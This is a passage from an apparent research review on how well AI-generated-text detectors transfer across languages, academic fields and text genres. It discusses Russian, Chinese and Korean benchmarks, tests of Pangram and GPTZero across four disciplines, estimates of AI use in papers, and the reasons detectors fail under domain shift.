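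### Academic text outside English

Very little of this evidence concerns scientific papers. M4 has no scientific text outside English, and the 2025 competition lists no scientific category for its multilingual test. Wu and colleagues include academic writing, but their scores for new languages average it with five other kinds of text. *AINL-Eval 2025 Shared Task* (2025) uses scientific abstracts, but all of them are in Russian. None of these experiments trained a detector on papers in one language and tested it on papers in another.

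Detection can be difficult even when the language stays the same. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Kim and Lee (2026) compared Korean student essays, newspaper editorials and paper abstracts. The language model wrote each abstract from the full body of the paper. Kim and Lee matched the human and machine texts in length and punctuation, so detectors could not rely on either. Their own detector combines 47 features of Korean, such as spacing, word endings and levels of politeness. They trained it on text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and tested it on text from that model and four others.

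Its AUROC for fully machine-written text was .996 on editorials, .912 on essays and .740 on abstracts. It had only 338 abstracts to train on, compared with 5,566 essays, which may have lowered its score on abstracts. But the score of Binoculars, which doesn't train on such texts, also fell from .886 on essays to .489 on abstracts, no better than guessing. The abstract test had just 79 texts, so the scores on abstracts are rough.

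Kim and Lee suggest that the rigid conventions of abstracts leave people and machines little room to differ. In the English competition that Dugan and colleagues ran, however, abstracts were among the easiest texts to classify. The competing detectors caught 74.6% of the machine-written abstracts on average, compared with 58.1% of the poems, and the organisers suggest that the formulaic style of abstracts made them easy. Rigid conventions alone can't explain both results. A fixed format might make detection easier when the generator departs from it consistently, and harder when the generator follows it closely. Kim and Lee's generators probably followed it closely, because they had the whole paper to work from and instructions to use the formal style of Korean abstracts.

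Kim and Lee also tested their detector across genres. On essays edited by a language model, it had an AUROC of .851 when trained on essays and .693 when trained on abstracts. The detector trained on abstracts scored only .669 on edited abstracts. A change of genre can't explain that low score, because the training and test texts were both abstracts.

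## New fields within Russian and Chinese academic writing

*AINL-Eval 2025 Shared Task* describes a 2025 Russian competition that kept the language and genre the same but changed the scientific field. The organisers assembled 52,305 abstracts from 12 fields, from mathematics and medicine to law and philology. People wrote some of the abstracts, and five language models wrote the rest. Economics and biology appeared only in the final test.

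Each model received the title and keywords of a real paper, always with the same prompt. The prompt included an instruction not to begin with "In this article", and the organisers rewrote other stock openings afterwards, which made it harder for a detector to rely on the first few words.

Participants had to identify whether a human or a specific model wrote each abstract. The training data contained abstracts by humans, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.3. In the development phase, ten teams tested their systems on the familiar fields, with some abstracts by GigaChat-Lite, a model missing from the training data. The final test used DeepSeek-V3 as the unseen model and added the two new fields. The table gives accuracy in percent.

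| System | Development phase | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| Winning team | 91.2 | 86.4 |
| Second team | 87.0 | 84.6 |
| Third team in the final | 81.6 | 81.6 |
| Word-frequency baseline | 80.8 | 81.1 |

The winner fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a language model much larger than RoBERTa. *GigaCheck*, by Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues, describes the method. The second team changed systems between phases, so its two scores are not directly comparable. The baseline is a simple classifier that weights words by how often they occur in a text and how rare they are in other texts. Two more teams entered the final and scored about 21%, roughly the score expected from random guessing among five authors. One of them had scored 80.0% in the development phase, so a faulty submission file seems more likely than a real loss of accuracy.

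### What could have caused the drop

The winner's accuracy fell by almost five percentage points, equivalent to about 300 of the 6,169 test abstracts. The new fields, economics and biology, may have contributed, but the unseen model changed at the same time, and that change could explain the whole fall.

The organisers state that the labels are evenly distributed, and the size of each set is consistent with five equal groups: humans, the three familiar models and one unseen model. A system that never identifies the unseen model can therefore score at most about 80%. To reach 91.2% in the development phase, the winner must have correctly identified at least 56% of the abstracts by GigaChat, the unseen model in that phase. To reach 86.4% in the final, it needed to identify at least 32% of those by DeepSeek. If the winner identified 24 percentage points fewer of DeepSeek's abstracts than of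 GigaChat's, that alone would account for the drop in accuracy, which amounts to 300 abstracts.

The baseline's steady 81% fits this explanation. Five other systems in the development phase also scored within about two points of 80%, as expected if they identified nearly all the abstracts from the four familiar sources and missed those from the unseen model. The baseline scored slightly above 80%, so either the groups are not exactly equal or it labelled a few of the unseen model's abstracts correctly. If it missed nearly all of that model's abstracts in the final, it must have labelled almost all the others correctly, including those from economics and biology. The new fields would then have reduced its accuracy very little.

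The development scores may also be somewhat inflated. In that phase, teams could submit as often as they liked and see their results, which let them tune their systems to GigaChat. The winner submitted 29 times. In the final phase, teams had one week and five attempts.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, a change of subject group reduced RoBERTa's performance much more when it had to name the generator than when it only had to tell human from machine text. Even a proven loss from the new fields might therefore not apply to a journal that only wants to know whether a text is machine-generated.

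Human and machine abstracts were probably easy to tell apart in every field. Human abstracts averaged 126 words, while the models' averages ranged from about 50 for GigaChat to 86 for GPT-4 Turbo. The human abstracts also contained ten times as many digits, presumably because a model given only a title and keywords has no results to report. A detector could use both differences equally well in biology and physics. An author who gives a model the full paper and asks for 130 words would remove most of this advantage, so the competition may understate how much a new field matters for text produced that way.

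### Scores by field

There is no table of the winner's results by field and author. With it, one could compare the system's accuracy on the four familiar authors in economics and biology with its accuracy on them in the other fields, and count separately how often it confused human with machine text. Some fields may simply be harder, so a second system trained on economics and biology would also have to classify the same abstracts.

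The organisers give no scores by field, but they released the correct author labels after the competition and kept the test open for new submissions. They don't say in their paper whether the released files record each abstract's field, but a topic classifier could probably recover most of the fields from the text. An even better experiment would be to train a detector on nine of the ten fields in the training data, test it on the tenth, and repeat this for each field, keeping the generators the same.

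The only published breakdown by field appears to be for a different task, finding the words a person has changed in a machine-written abstract. Malykh, one of the competition's organisers, and Dorosh trained systems for this task on the competition's data (*Detection of Human Edits in Russian Scientific Machine-Generated Texts*, 2026). F1 was .973 in biology and .990 in economics, both new fields, compared with .938 to .996 in the eight fields used in training. Mathematics and IT were the hardest, although both were among those eight.

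The unseen generator, DeepSeek, lowered scores far more. The best system used a Russian version of RoBERTa with an extra layer that takes the labels of neighbouring words into account. It scored .982 on the test set but .533 on DeepSeek's abstracts. Without the extra layer, the scores were .939 and .908. The layer had apparently learned patterns specific to the generators in the training data.

These results are indirect evidence that the generator caused the winner's drop. The edits changed about 1% of words, and a system that finds them this reliably may be recognising a few alterations that recur in every field. Distinguishing a biologist's abstract from a machine-generated one could depend much more on the subject.

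### Chinese academic writing as source and target

*C-ReD* (2026) kept the generator fixed and changed the kind of text. Its human texts are news articles, film reviews, essays from China's university entrance exam, answers from the website Zhihu, and academic writing. The academic texts are the abstracts and introductions of 500 papers from ChinaXiv, a Chinese preprint server. Nine models wrote counterparts, working from the title and keywords for each abstract, and from the title, keywords and abstract for each introduction. The prompts specified a length, unlike the Russian prompt.

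The researchers trained RoBERTa detectors of two sizes on one of five kinds of text and tested them on all five. The same model, either GPT-4o or Qwen2.5, generated the machine text for both training and testing. The table gives the AUROC on academic writing.

| Trained on | GPT-4o, base size | GPT-4o, large | Qwen2.5, base size | Qwen2.5, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | .963 | .967 | .980 | .744 |
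| News | .933 | .947 | .720 | .901 |
| Questions and answers | .903 | .943 | .898 | .947 |
| Exam essays | .806 | .874 | .849 | .877 |
| Film reviews | .668 | .781 | .767 | .797 |

The .744 looks like a failed training run or a misprint, since the same detector scored .940 on news. Apart from that score, training on academic writing worked best, and training on film reviews lowered scores by .19 to .29. Training on news worked almost as well as training on academic writing for detecting GPT-4o's text, but the smaller detector trained on news scored only .720 on Qwen's text.

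Detectors transferred better from Zhihu answers to academic writing than in the other direction. With GPT-4o's text, the smaller detector scored .903 on academic writing after training on answers, but .800 on answers after training on academic writing. The other three detectors showed the same pattern.

All these scores are AUROCs, so they don't measure any accuracy lost when a threshold no longer fits. They also don't measure how well detectors transfer from one science to another, because *C-ReD* treats the 500 papers as a single kind of text.

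Before any training on *C-ReD*, academic writing was among the hardest kinds of text to classify. A zero-shot detector that uses average token probabilities had an AUROC of .733 on it, compared with .934 on Zhihu answers. *C-ReD* attributes this to the fluency of machine prose and its close resemblance to academic style. However, most of the zero-shot scores were computed with GPT-J, a 2021 model trained mainly on English, which may give poor estimates of how predictable a Chinese paper is.

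Fine-tuning on all five kinds of text from seven generators removed most of the difficulty. The smaller RoBERTa then scored .938 on academic writing, compared with .912 on exam essays. On academic text from two generators it had not trained on, it scored .972 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and .908 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its scores on the seven generators it had trained on ranged from .882 to .965. In these tests, a new genre could lower scores far more than a new generator did, the opposite of what the Russian results suggest about generators and fields. However, the detectors in *C-ReD* had more generators to learn from and didn't have to identify which one wrote a text.

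Prompts had a smaller effect. When GPT-4o wrote academic text from simpler instructions, the smaller detector's AUROC fell from .957 to .920.

### Zero-shot and supervised detectors on five kinds of Chinese text

*C-HAT-Bench* has no scientific writing, but it compares how the performance of zero-shot and supervised detectors varies between kinds of text. It has 1,000 human-written texts each from news, criminal case documents, Zhihu answers, Wikipedia and modern literature, nearly all 1,000 to 1,700 characters long. Six models released in 2026, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, produced about 240,000 variants by continuing the texts, filling gaps in them, rewriting them or writing new ones from prompts. *C-HAT-Bench* tested ten zero-shot and seven supervised detectors without further training. The table gives the average AUROC for two detectors of each type.

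| Detector | Law | Encyclopedia | Questions and answers | News | Literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecDetect (zero-shot) | .958 | .875 | .868 | .790 | .675 |
| Binoculars (zero-shot) | .801 | .736 | .702 | .662 | .809 |
| ReMoDetect (supervised) | .923 | .854 | .690 | .870 | .627 |
| BLOOMZ-3B (supervised) | .837 | .874 | .858 | .894 | .594 |

SpecDetect measures how strongly token probabilities fluctuate across a text. Like most of the zero-shot detectors, it did best on law and worst on literature. The researchers suggest that the fixed vocabulary and structure of legal documents make machine text easier to detect, while literature varies too much to give a consistent signal.

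They also report that scores varied more among supervised detectors, whose interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores) averaged .31, compared with .18 for zero-shot detectors. But this range pools different detectors within each kind of text, so it largely reflects differences in quality between them. RADAR and OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, both built for English, scored between .27 and .58 and widened the range considerably.

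The gap between a detector's scores on its best and worst kinds of text is a more direct measure of sensitivity. Calculated from the benchmark's averages, this gap is about .22 for zero-shot detectors and .23 for supervised ones. The variation is less predictable among supervised detectors, though. Law was the best category for eight of the ten zero-shot detectors but only three of the seven supervised ones, so someone choosing a supervised detector for a new kind of text can't safely infer its weak spots from another detector's results.

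In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a Chinese RoBERTa detector on one kind of text at a time. After training on news, it averaged 87.5% accuracy on the other four kinds, with little variation. After training on Zhihu answers, it averaged 79.9% and fell to 61.8% on law, even though law was the easiest category for most of the zero-shot detectors. Detectors trained on other kinds of text did worst on literature, averaging 78.2%, but training on literature worked well, with an average of 85.4% on the other kinds.

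These figures overstate the accuracy a publisher could expect, because the researchers used the test texts' labels to choose each threshold. They picked the one with the largest difference between recall and false positive rate, which a publisher without labelled texts could not do. Since the thresholds were already the best by this measure, a badly placed threshold can't explain the 61.8%. The detector's scores hardly separated human from machine legal texts.

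*C-HAT-Bench* and *C-ReD* took their news articles and Zhihu answers from the same collections, but reached different results about which is better for training a detector. In *C-ReD*, training on answers gave a higher average AUROC on other kinds of text than training on news in three of four comparisons. In *C-HAT-Bench*, training on news was clearly better. The test texts differed, since only *C-HAT-Bench* included court documents, and many of its machine texts were human texts that a model had partly replaced or rewritten. A training source that transfers well in one benchmark may therefore be a poor choice for another kind of text or another use of AI.

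## Commercial detectors on chemistry, computer science, political science and theology

A publisher that buys a commercial detector can't choose the detector's training texts and usually doesn't know what they are, so it can only test the finished product on papers from its own fields. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero on published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Among recent abstracts, both detectors flagged far more in theology and political science than in chemistry. It is less clear whether this makes them unfair to those fields.

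### Flag rates in four fields

The abstracts came from OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly publications. Karr and colleagues drew 100 from each field for 2013–2015 and another 100 for 2023–2025. They dropped papers without an accessible PDF and abstracts under 25 or over 500 words, which left 642. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, produced three rewrites of each abstract. It polished the abstract without the paper, polished it with the full paper as context, and wrote a new one from the paper. Both detectors give scores from 0 to 1, and the study counted a score of .50 or more as a flag.

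The table gives the percentage flagged for 2023–2025. "Polished" refers to the rewrites for which Gemini saw only the abstract.

| Field | Abstracts | As published, Pangram | As published, GPTZero | Polished, Pangram | Polished, GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 95 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 73.7 | 46.3 |
| Computer science | 83 | 9.6 | 6.0 | 69.9 | 36.1 |
| Political science | 79 | 24.1 | 15.2 | 86.1 | 54.4 |
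| Theology | 79 | 26.6 | 15.2 | 92.4 | 58.2 |

These percentages come from small counts. Pangram flagged 2 published abstracts in chemistry, 8 in computer science, 19 in political science and 21 in theology. The true rate could be from about 1% to 7% in chemistry and from about 18% to 37% in theology. The difference between those two fields is too large to attribute to chance, but the difference between political science and theology could easily be chance.

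Karr and colleagues call these figures flag rates, not false positive rates, because nobody knows which of the recent authors used AI. Flags on the polished abstracts may not be errors either. Gemini was prompted to make the abstract "sound better and more human-like" and to change at least something, with no instruction to limit the changes to grammar. A journal that allows only copy-editing might want a detector to flag the result.

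Pangram had classed very few polished peer reviews as AI-written, though that count excluded reviews it labeled "mixed". Borderline scores can't explain much of the difference, because three-quarters of the recent polished abstracts scored above .93. The prompt given to Gemini may have led to heavier rewriting.

Abstracts that Gemini wrote from the paper were easier to detect. For 2023–2025, Pangram missed 2.7% of them and GPTZero missed 14.9%. Karr and colleagues also had GPT-5 Nano, a general-purpose model, judge the texts. It flagged 46.7% of the published abstracts from 2013–2015, which makes it useless for screening.

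### Long and academic words

Karr and colleagues found that scores in the 2023–2025 collection rose with the share of words of at least ten characters and with the share of words on the Academic Word List, a standard list of 570 words common in scholarly prose. The rank correlations were between .30 and .35 for both detectors and remained positive after adjusting for length. Texts with more numbers and symbols scored slightly lower. Karr and colleagues argue from this that detector errors are "structured, not random", and that academic vocabulary raises scores outside STEM.

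The correlations don't support so strong a claim. They pool the published abstracts with their rewrites, so they may mostly reflect how Gemini changes an abstract. If Gemini adds long words and the detectors recognize Gemini's text, long words will accompany high scores even if the detectors don't use word length. When Karr and colleagues averaged the four versions of each paper and compared papers with one another, the correlations fell to between .07 and .15.

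The older collection also counts against the vocabulary explanation. Its correlations were about as strong, at .26 to .36, although neither detector flagged any published abstracts from those years. If differences in vocabulary between fields had produced the correlations, comparing texts only within their own field should have weakened them, but for Pangram it strengthened them to about .41 to .42.

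### Abstracts from before ChatGPT

Neither detector flagged any of the 306 published abstracts from 2013–2015, which included 74 in theology and 78 in political science. If the detectors mistook the ordinary style of theology for machine writing, they should have flagged some of these abstracts, which predate ChatGPT. Pangram's average score was nearly the same for STEM and the other two fields, and GPTZero's was slightly lower outside STEM. The absence of flags among the 74 theology abstracts is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 4% in that field, but not with a rate of 26.6%. Pangram also falsely flagged only one of Nakajima and Mizuno's 5,000 older PNAS abstracts, which suggests that the absence of flags here was not due to chance.

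The rewrites provide another check, because Gemini polished the older abstracts with the same prompt. These are Pangram's average scores for the polished versions.

| Field | 2013–2015 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | .698 | .777 |
| Computer science | .567 | .736 |
| Political science | .717 | .877 |
| Theology | .682 | .933 |

In the older period, theology scored about the same as chemistry. A constant bias against theological prose would have raised the theology scores in that period too.

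Pangram's sensitivity to machine text varied by field, though. When Gemini polished the older abstracts with access to the full paper, the average score was .923 in political science and .687 in computer science, a statistically significant difference. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, a later version of Pangram missed 31.4% of rewrites in the physical sciences and 33.4% in the life sciences, somewhat more than in the social sciences. Pangram would therefore probably catch fewer computer scientists than political scientists if both groups used AI equally often. This could explain part of the gap between those two fields, but not the gap between chemistry and theology.

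Tests on old texts share a weakness, because the detector may have been trained on the same abstracts, labeled human. Vendors train on writing from before ChatGPT because they can be confident that people wrote it. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, raises this objection to a similar test. An article in the *Pan African Review* had argued that detectors are biased against African writers because of their careful English. The blogger Cremieux ran Pangram on 150 of the journal's articles from before 2024, and it flagged none of them. The share of articles flagged rose in 2024 and then steeply in 2025 and 2026. As with the theology abstracts, the timing suggests AI use, unless Pangram had learned the older articles in training.

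Greater use of AI also doesn't easily explain the full rise in the average score of polished theology abstracts, from .682 in the older period to .933 in the recent one. Suppose that some recent abstracts already contained AI text and that their polished versions all scored the maximum of 1, while the rest still averaged .682. About 79% of the recent abstracts would have to have contained AI text to produce an average of .933, three times the share that Pangram flagged. Recent theology abstracts probably differ from older ones in some other way too. They may come from different journals or countries, or their authors may have picked up habits from reading AI text. Pangram may also have given lower scores to polished versions of abstracts it had trained on.

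Pangram gave hardly any of the recent published abstracts middling scores, and raising the threshold from .50 to .60 left the share flagged at 14.9%. A gradual change in human style should produce many middling scores, but their scarcity is only weak evidence against such a change, because a detector trained on clearly human and clearly machine text may give extreme scores to almost everything.

### Independent estimates of AI use

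Most independent estimates find the heaviest AI use in computer science, so greater use by theologians and political scientists probably doesn't explain the detectors' results in those fields. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* estimated the AI-modified share of computer science abstracts on arXiv at 22.5% by September 2024, and found the smallest increases in mathematics and in the Nature journals. *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) also found more AI use in disciplines that rely on computational methods. It used 48 detectors, each trained for a particular field and prompt, which should reduce domain shift.

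Dividing Pangram's flag rates by its average scores for the older polished abstracts, as a stand-in for recall, roughly corrects for missed texts. This would put AI use at about 3% in chemistry, 17% in computer science, 34% in political science and 39% in theology. The calculation assumes that there are no false positives and that real authors' AI edits resemble Gemini's. The computer science figure is not far from the arXiv estimate, but the chemistry figure looks low, since Gray (2025) concludes in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* that more than 10% of all papers published in 2024 show signs of AI involvement. However, only two chemistry abstracts were flagged, so the corrected rate there could be as high as about 10%.

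Gray's method doesn't use a detector. It counts papers containing words that language models use unusually often, such as "crucial" and "additionally", and compares the count with the number expected from earlier growth. Use of "additionally" grew by at most 9% a year from 2016 to 2022, then by 20% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. In 2024, about 731,000 more papers than expected contained at least two of eight such words, an excess equal to 12.2% of that year's papers. The excess was only 0.6% for the control words "red", "blue" and "yellow". When only titles and abstracts were searched, the excess for two of the eight words was 1.4%, presumably because abstracts are too short to contain many of them.

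This approach compares a field's writing with its own earlier writing, so a field that has always used these words often doesn't look machine-written. Gray notes, for example, that business studies used some of these words more before language models than most other fields did afterward. But word counts can't separate AI use from people adopting the same vocabulary, and they can't be used to judge an individual paper.

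In the single-field estimates Gray also reviews, at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in PubMed showed signs of AI in 2024, but only about 2% of dentistry abstracts did in 2023, and linguistics showed no rise until 2024. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) puts AI use in that field's abstracts at 15.3% in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025. Its method classed under 1% of abstracts from before 2023 as AI-influenced. Small samples could explain many of the differences it found between branches of engineering, as they could for the differences in the four-field test.

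Estimates of AI use in the same field vary considerably with the method. According to Gray, another study put AI involvement in computer science abstracts on arXiv as high as 35% in 2023, well above the later figure of 22.5%. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) lists a study in which one commercial detector put AI use in abstracts on language processing at 7% and another put it at 4%. The paper leaves out the study's third detector because that detector reported high AI use even in papers from before 2022.

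None of these figures is for theology, and the samples differ in other ways. arXiv holds preprints, while OpenAlex also indexes small journals worldwide. Gray reports that AI markers were about four times as common in papers from China, South Korea and Taiwan as in those from the United Kingdom and Australia. Karr and colleagues don't break their sample down by country. If the theology and political science abstracts came more often from authors who write in a second language and use AI to polish their English, differences between countries would explain part of the gap between fields.

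The high rates in theology could come from AI use, a change in how people write, or detector bias. To tell these apart, researchers would need recent abstracts with records of how they were drafted, including several hundred from each field written without AI. If the detectors flagged almost none of the abstracts written without AI, AI use would be the likely cause of the high rates. If they flagged many, researchers could test older texts that the vendors could not have trained on, such as unpublished manuscripts from before 2022. Flags on the older texts would indicate a bias against the field's usual style, while flags only on the recent ones would suggest that human writing had changed. If a detector flags none of about 300 human-written texts, its false positive rate is probably below 1%.

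### Other tests by discipline

All 72 human abstracts in Pratama's test of GPTZero and two other detectors appeared by 2021, so any flag on them is a false positive, whereas flagged text in recent papers may really be machine-generated. The test's uneven error rates across disciplines are therefore better evidence of bias than the recent theology figures. But each of its three groups (technology, social sciences and an "interdisciplinary" group taken entirely from educational technology journals) had only 24 human abstracts, so one extra mistake changes a group's rate by more than four percentage points. The test also dates from late 2024 and did not include Pangram.

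Many other audits of commercial detectors contain no scholarly writing. The Decoder describes a University of Chicago audit that used 1,992 human passages from product and restaurant reviews, blogs, news, novels and résumés. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) used essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT, and both GPTZero and Pangram rarely labeled these as AI. Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when the researchers also counted its "mixed" label. GPTZero's was ten times higher when they counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident verdicts. A university that treats any sign of AI as misconduct therefore faces a higher false positive rate than one that acts only on the "AI" label.

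### The vendors' own figures

The vendors' published benchmarks report results by kind of text but not by academic discipline. *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* (Emi, 2025) gives Pangram's false positive rate for 22 kinds of text, including 0.001% for scientific abstracts and 0.23% for recipes. Emi, who works at Pangram, writes that scientific papers are harder to classify because they are formulaic, but that Pangram handles them well because so many are available for training. That advantage might not extend to fields with few papers online.

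*Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the model card for the version after the one in the four-field test, reports false positive rates of 0.02% for English academic writing and 0.01% for biomedical papers. It gives no separate figure for the humanities or social sciences. The card warns that reference sections and dense equations are more prone to false positives, which suggests that false positives would be more common in STEM than in theology.

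Karr and colleagues contrast these claims with the 14.9% of recent abstracts that Pangram flagged. The two don't necessarily conflict, because the vendors' rates are for text known to be human. Pangram made no mistakes on the older abstracts, which are known to be human.

The claims about missed text are harder to reconcile with independent tests. Masrour and colleagues report a miss rate of 0.00% on 48,443 machine-written academic texts, but Nakajima and Mizuno found that a corrected release of the same version missed more than a quarter of rewrites in every group of fields. The card doesn't explain how the company produced its machine texts. If a model wrote them from scratch, they were probably much easier to detect than rewrites.

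Some vendor tests use held-out texts from the same datasets as the training texts, which can hide a detector's reliance on quirks of those datasets. Emi recounts that an early version of Pangram did very well on held-out Wikipedia articles but badly on articles that staff had collected by hand. The dataset had garbled the phonetic spelling of names in the human articles, and the detector had learned to look for the garbling. The company now tests on both held-out and hand-collected texts.

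In *GPTZero AI Detection Benchmarking*, Adam and Cui report a false positive rate of 0.08% and a recall of 99.6%, averaged over essays, creative writing, product reviews and academic peer reviews. The peer reviews all concern machine learning. In the four-field test, GPTZero missed about 15% of the abstracts that Gemini had written from the paper, so its recall on that benchmark doesn't carry over to abstracts. Adam and Cui complain that researchers often don't name the version of GPTZero they tested, and Karr and colleagues don't name theirs.

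Both companies publish more about languages than about fields. Thomas lists GPTZero's results for 21 languages in *What is the best AI detector for multilingual detection?* Recall ranges from 96% in Ukrainian to 100% in Chinese, and false positive rates range from zero in several languages to 1% in Dutch. The post advertises false positive rates below 0.5%, but the rates for Dutch and Chinese (0.6%) are higher. GPTZero acknowledged on an earlier page that false positives were more common in other languages than in English, and gave a rate of 1.37% for German, compared with 0.3% in the newer post.

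On Adam and Cui's benchmark of 24 languages, Pangram 3.2 caught 96.5% of machine texts. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* independently tested the newer Pangram 4 on a different set of non-English machine texts and found that it caught only 70.8%. Pangram 4 produced few false positives, flagging just 2 of 20,100 web pages from the control period.

Only one of these multilingual figures is specifically for academic writing. Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 wrongly flagged one of 600 human academic texts (0.17%) that had gone through Google Translate. Rosati's detector flagged more than half of its Google-translated passages, so Pangram seems far less likely to flag text because it was translated. But the company tested its own detector, and its model card doesn't name the texts' original languages or fields.

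## Why a small change in the text can break a detector

A detector that works well on one collection of texts can fail on another for three reasons. The new texts may all score higher or lower than the old ones while the threshold stays the same. The detector may rely on shortcuts, cues that separate human from machine text only in its training data. Or the new texts may be so unlike the training data that training did not determine how to classify them. Accuracy and F1 can look similar in all three cases, but only the first is easy to fix, by setting a new threshold.

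### Moved scores under a fixed threshold

Suppose a detector gives human texts an average score of 0 and machine texts an average score of 2. The scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the threshold is 1. The table shows what happens if a new field moves every score by the same amount.

| Change in all scores | Human texts flagged | Machine texts missed | AUROC |
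|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 2.3% | .998 |
| +0.5 | 15.9% | 0.1% | .998 |
| +1 | 50% | under 0.01% | .998 |
| −0.5 | 0.1% | 15.9% | .998 |
| −1 | under 0.01% | 50% | .998 |

A shift of 0.5 is only a quarter of the distance between the two averages, but it multiplies the false positive rate by seven. AUROC stays the same because it depends on the difference between a machine score and a human score. That difference averages 2, with a standard deviation of about 0.71, so it is positive 99.8% of the time regardless of the shift.

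Moving the threshold by the size of the shift would restore the original error rates. But a journal that sees more flags in a new field can't tell from the flags alone whether the scores have shifted or more of its authors use AI.

Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026), in *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, found a real case much like the last row. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on a varied collection of human text and text from GPT-2, GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-J. They tested it on 1,199 human news articles and 3,597 articles that Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma wrote for the same headlines, all cut to about 150 words. The AUROC was .995, so the detector scored almost every machine article higher than almost every human one. But at the usual threshold of 0.5, it caught only 48% of the machine articles, while wrongly flagging one human article.

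A second RoBERTa detector, trained on human and ChatGPT answers to questions, wrongly flagged 43.4% of the same human-written articles as machine-generated. Its AUROC was .806, so no threshold would have made it reliable.

A change that affects only one group can have a similar effect. For example, the different temperatures in the GPT-2 experiment could have shifted the machine scores without changing the human ones.

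### Shortcuts

Researchers can easily spot some shortcuts by looking at the data, such as the curly quotation marks in the rewritten PNAS abstracts. To find less obvious ones, they use feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of a text contributed to its score. A common method, SHAP, divides the gap between a text's score and the detector's average score among the text's features. Each feature's share is the average change in the score when SHAP adds that feature to different combinations of the others.

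Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, applied SHAP to detectors that use only measurable features of a text, such as sentence lengths or the share of pronouns. For each of two datasets, PAN and COLING, they kept the 30 most useful of 38 features and trained four standard classifiers. PAN contains essays, news and fiction. COLING is the English part of the 2025 competition whose training data included peer reviews. The table gives F1 out of 100. Its last row shows the F1 from flagging every text, calculated from the share of machine texts.

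| Classifier | PAN texts, trained on PAN | PAN texts, trained on COLING | COLING texts, trained on COLING | COLING texts, trained on PAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 97.3 | 78.1 | 76.8 | 76.6 |
| XGBoost | 96.9 | 78.6 | 78.5 | 67.2 |
| Random forest | 95.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 | 74.9 |
| Logistic regression | 95.5 | 82.8 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| None: flag everything | 78.4 | 78.4 | 77.1 | 77.1 |

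The four classifiers scored 13 to 19 points lower on PAN texts when trained on COLING instead of PAN, and two of them then scored within half a point of what they would have scored by flagging every text. Pudasaini and colleagues also point to XGBoost's fall from 96.9 on PAN to 67.2 on COLING as a failure to generalize. Most of that fall occurs because the COLING texts are harder, since XGBoost scored only 78.5 on them even when trained on COLING. Two of the classifiers scored about the same on COLING whichever dataset they were trained on.

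The COLING scores also don't show the high false positive rate. In an analysis of 10,000 COLING texts, the random forest trained on COLING wrongly flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human-written ones (74%) as machine-generated.

SHAP showed that the classifiers relied on different features in the two datasets. On PAN, the most influential feature was the variety of parts of speech. On COLING, it was the number of paragraphs, followed by how much a standard compression program could shrink the text. Human texts that the random forest classified correctly had a median of 17 paragraphs, while those it wrongly flagged had a median of one, the same as the machine texts it caught. An abstract is usually a single paragraph, so a detector that relies on paragraph count would tend to flag abstracts whoever wrote them.

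Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that the detectors had learned features of the datasets rather than signs of machine authorship. The paragraph count supports this well, but the evidence on parts of speech is weaker. They define the variety of parts of speech as an entropy, which can't exceed about 5.6 bits even with 50 grammatical categories. They report an average of about 2.3 for human texts in PAN and 12.0 in COLING, so they seem to have calculated it differently for the two datasets, which alone could break a detector that relies on it.

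Morloher and colleagues used SHAP to estimate how much individual words affected RoBERTa's score. In 50 machine-written news articles that RoBERTa had caught, the words that raised the score most included "If", "interested" and "questions". The models that wrote the articles tended to end them by inviting readers to get in touch, which reporters don't usually do. These invitations are a real sign of machine writing, but they would be of little use for detecting machine-written abstracts, which don't address the reader in this way.

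Specific details had the opposite effect. In one article that the detectors misclassified, the names of a courthouse, a judge and other people lowered the score, although a model had made up the story. A model writing an abstract from a full paper has plenty of real details to include.

The same RoBERTa detector flagged 339 of 2,000 human-written Wikipedia introductions (17%), compared with one of the 1,199 human-written news articles. The Wikipedia test used a different generator, GPT-3 Curie, but that can't have affected the false positive rate, which depends only on the human texts. No single threshold would have suited both collections, because lowering it to catch more machine-written news articles would also have flagged more human-written Wikipedia introductions.

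Morloher and colleagues suggest that the detector mistook formal, uniform prose for machine writing. But they did not measure how uniform the prose was, and they examined only a few of the 339 texts. In one of these, the words that raised the score most were "John", "original" and "an", which aren't especially formal.

To find a more general explanation, Xia and colleagues tested fine-tuned detectors across six prompts, seven generators and four kinds of text. They compared each detector's performance with the changes in 80 linguistic features between training and testing. These changes explained part of the losses in performance. Which features mattered depended on both the training data and the test, so a feature that is reliable in one setting may be misleading in another.

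### Texts that the training data leave uncovered

Two detectors can agree on every text in the training field and still disagree on texts from a new field. Training gives no reason to prefer either, so which one a developer gets is partly luck.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, turned this idea into a limit on a classifier's error in a new field:

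ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

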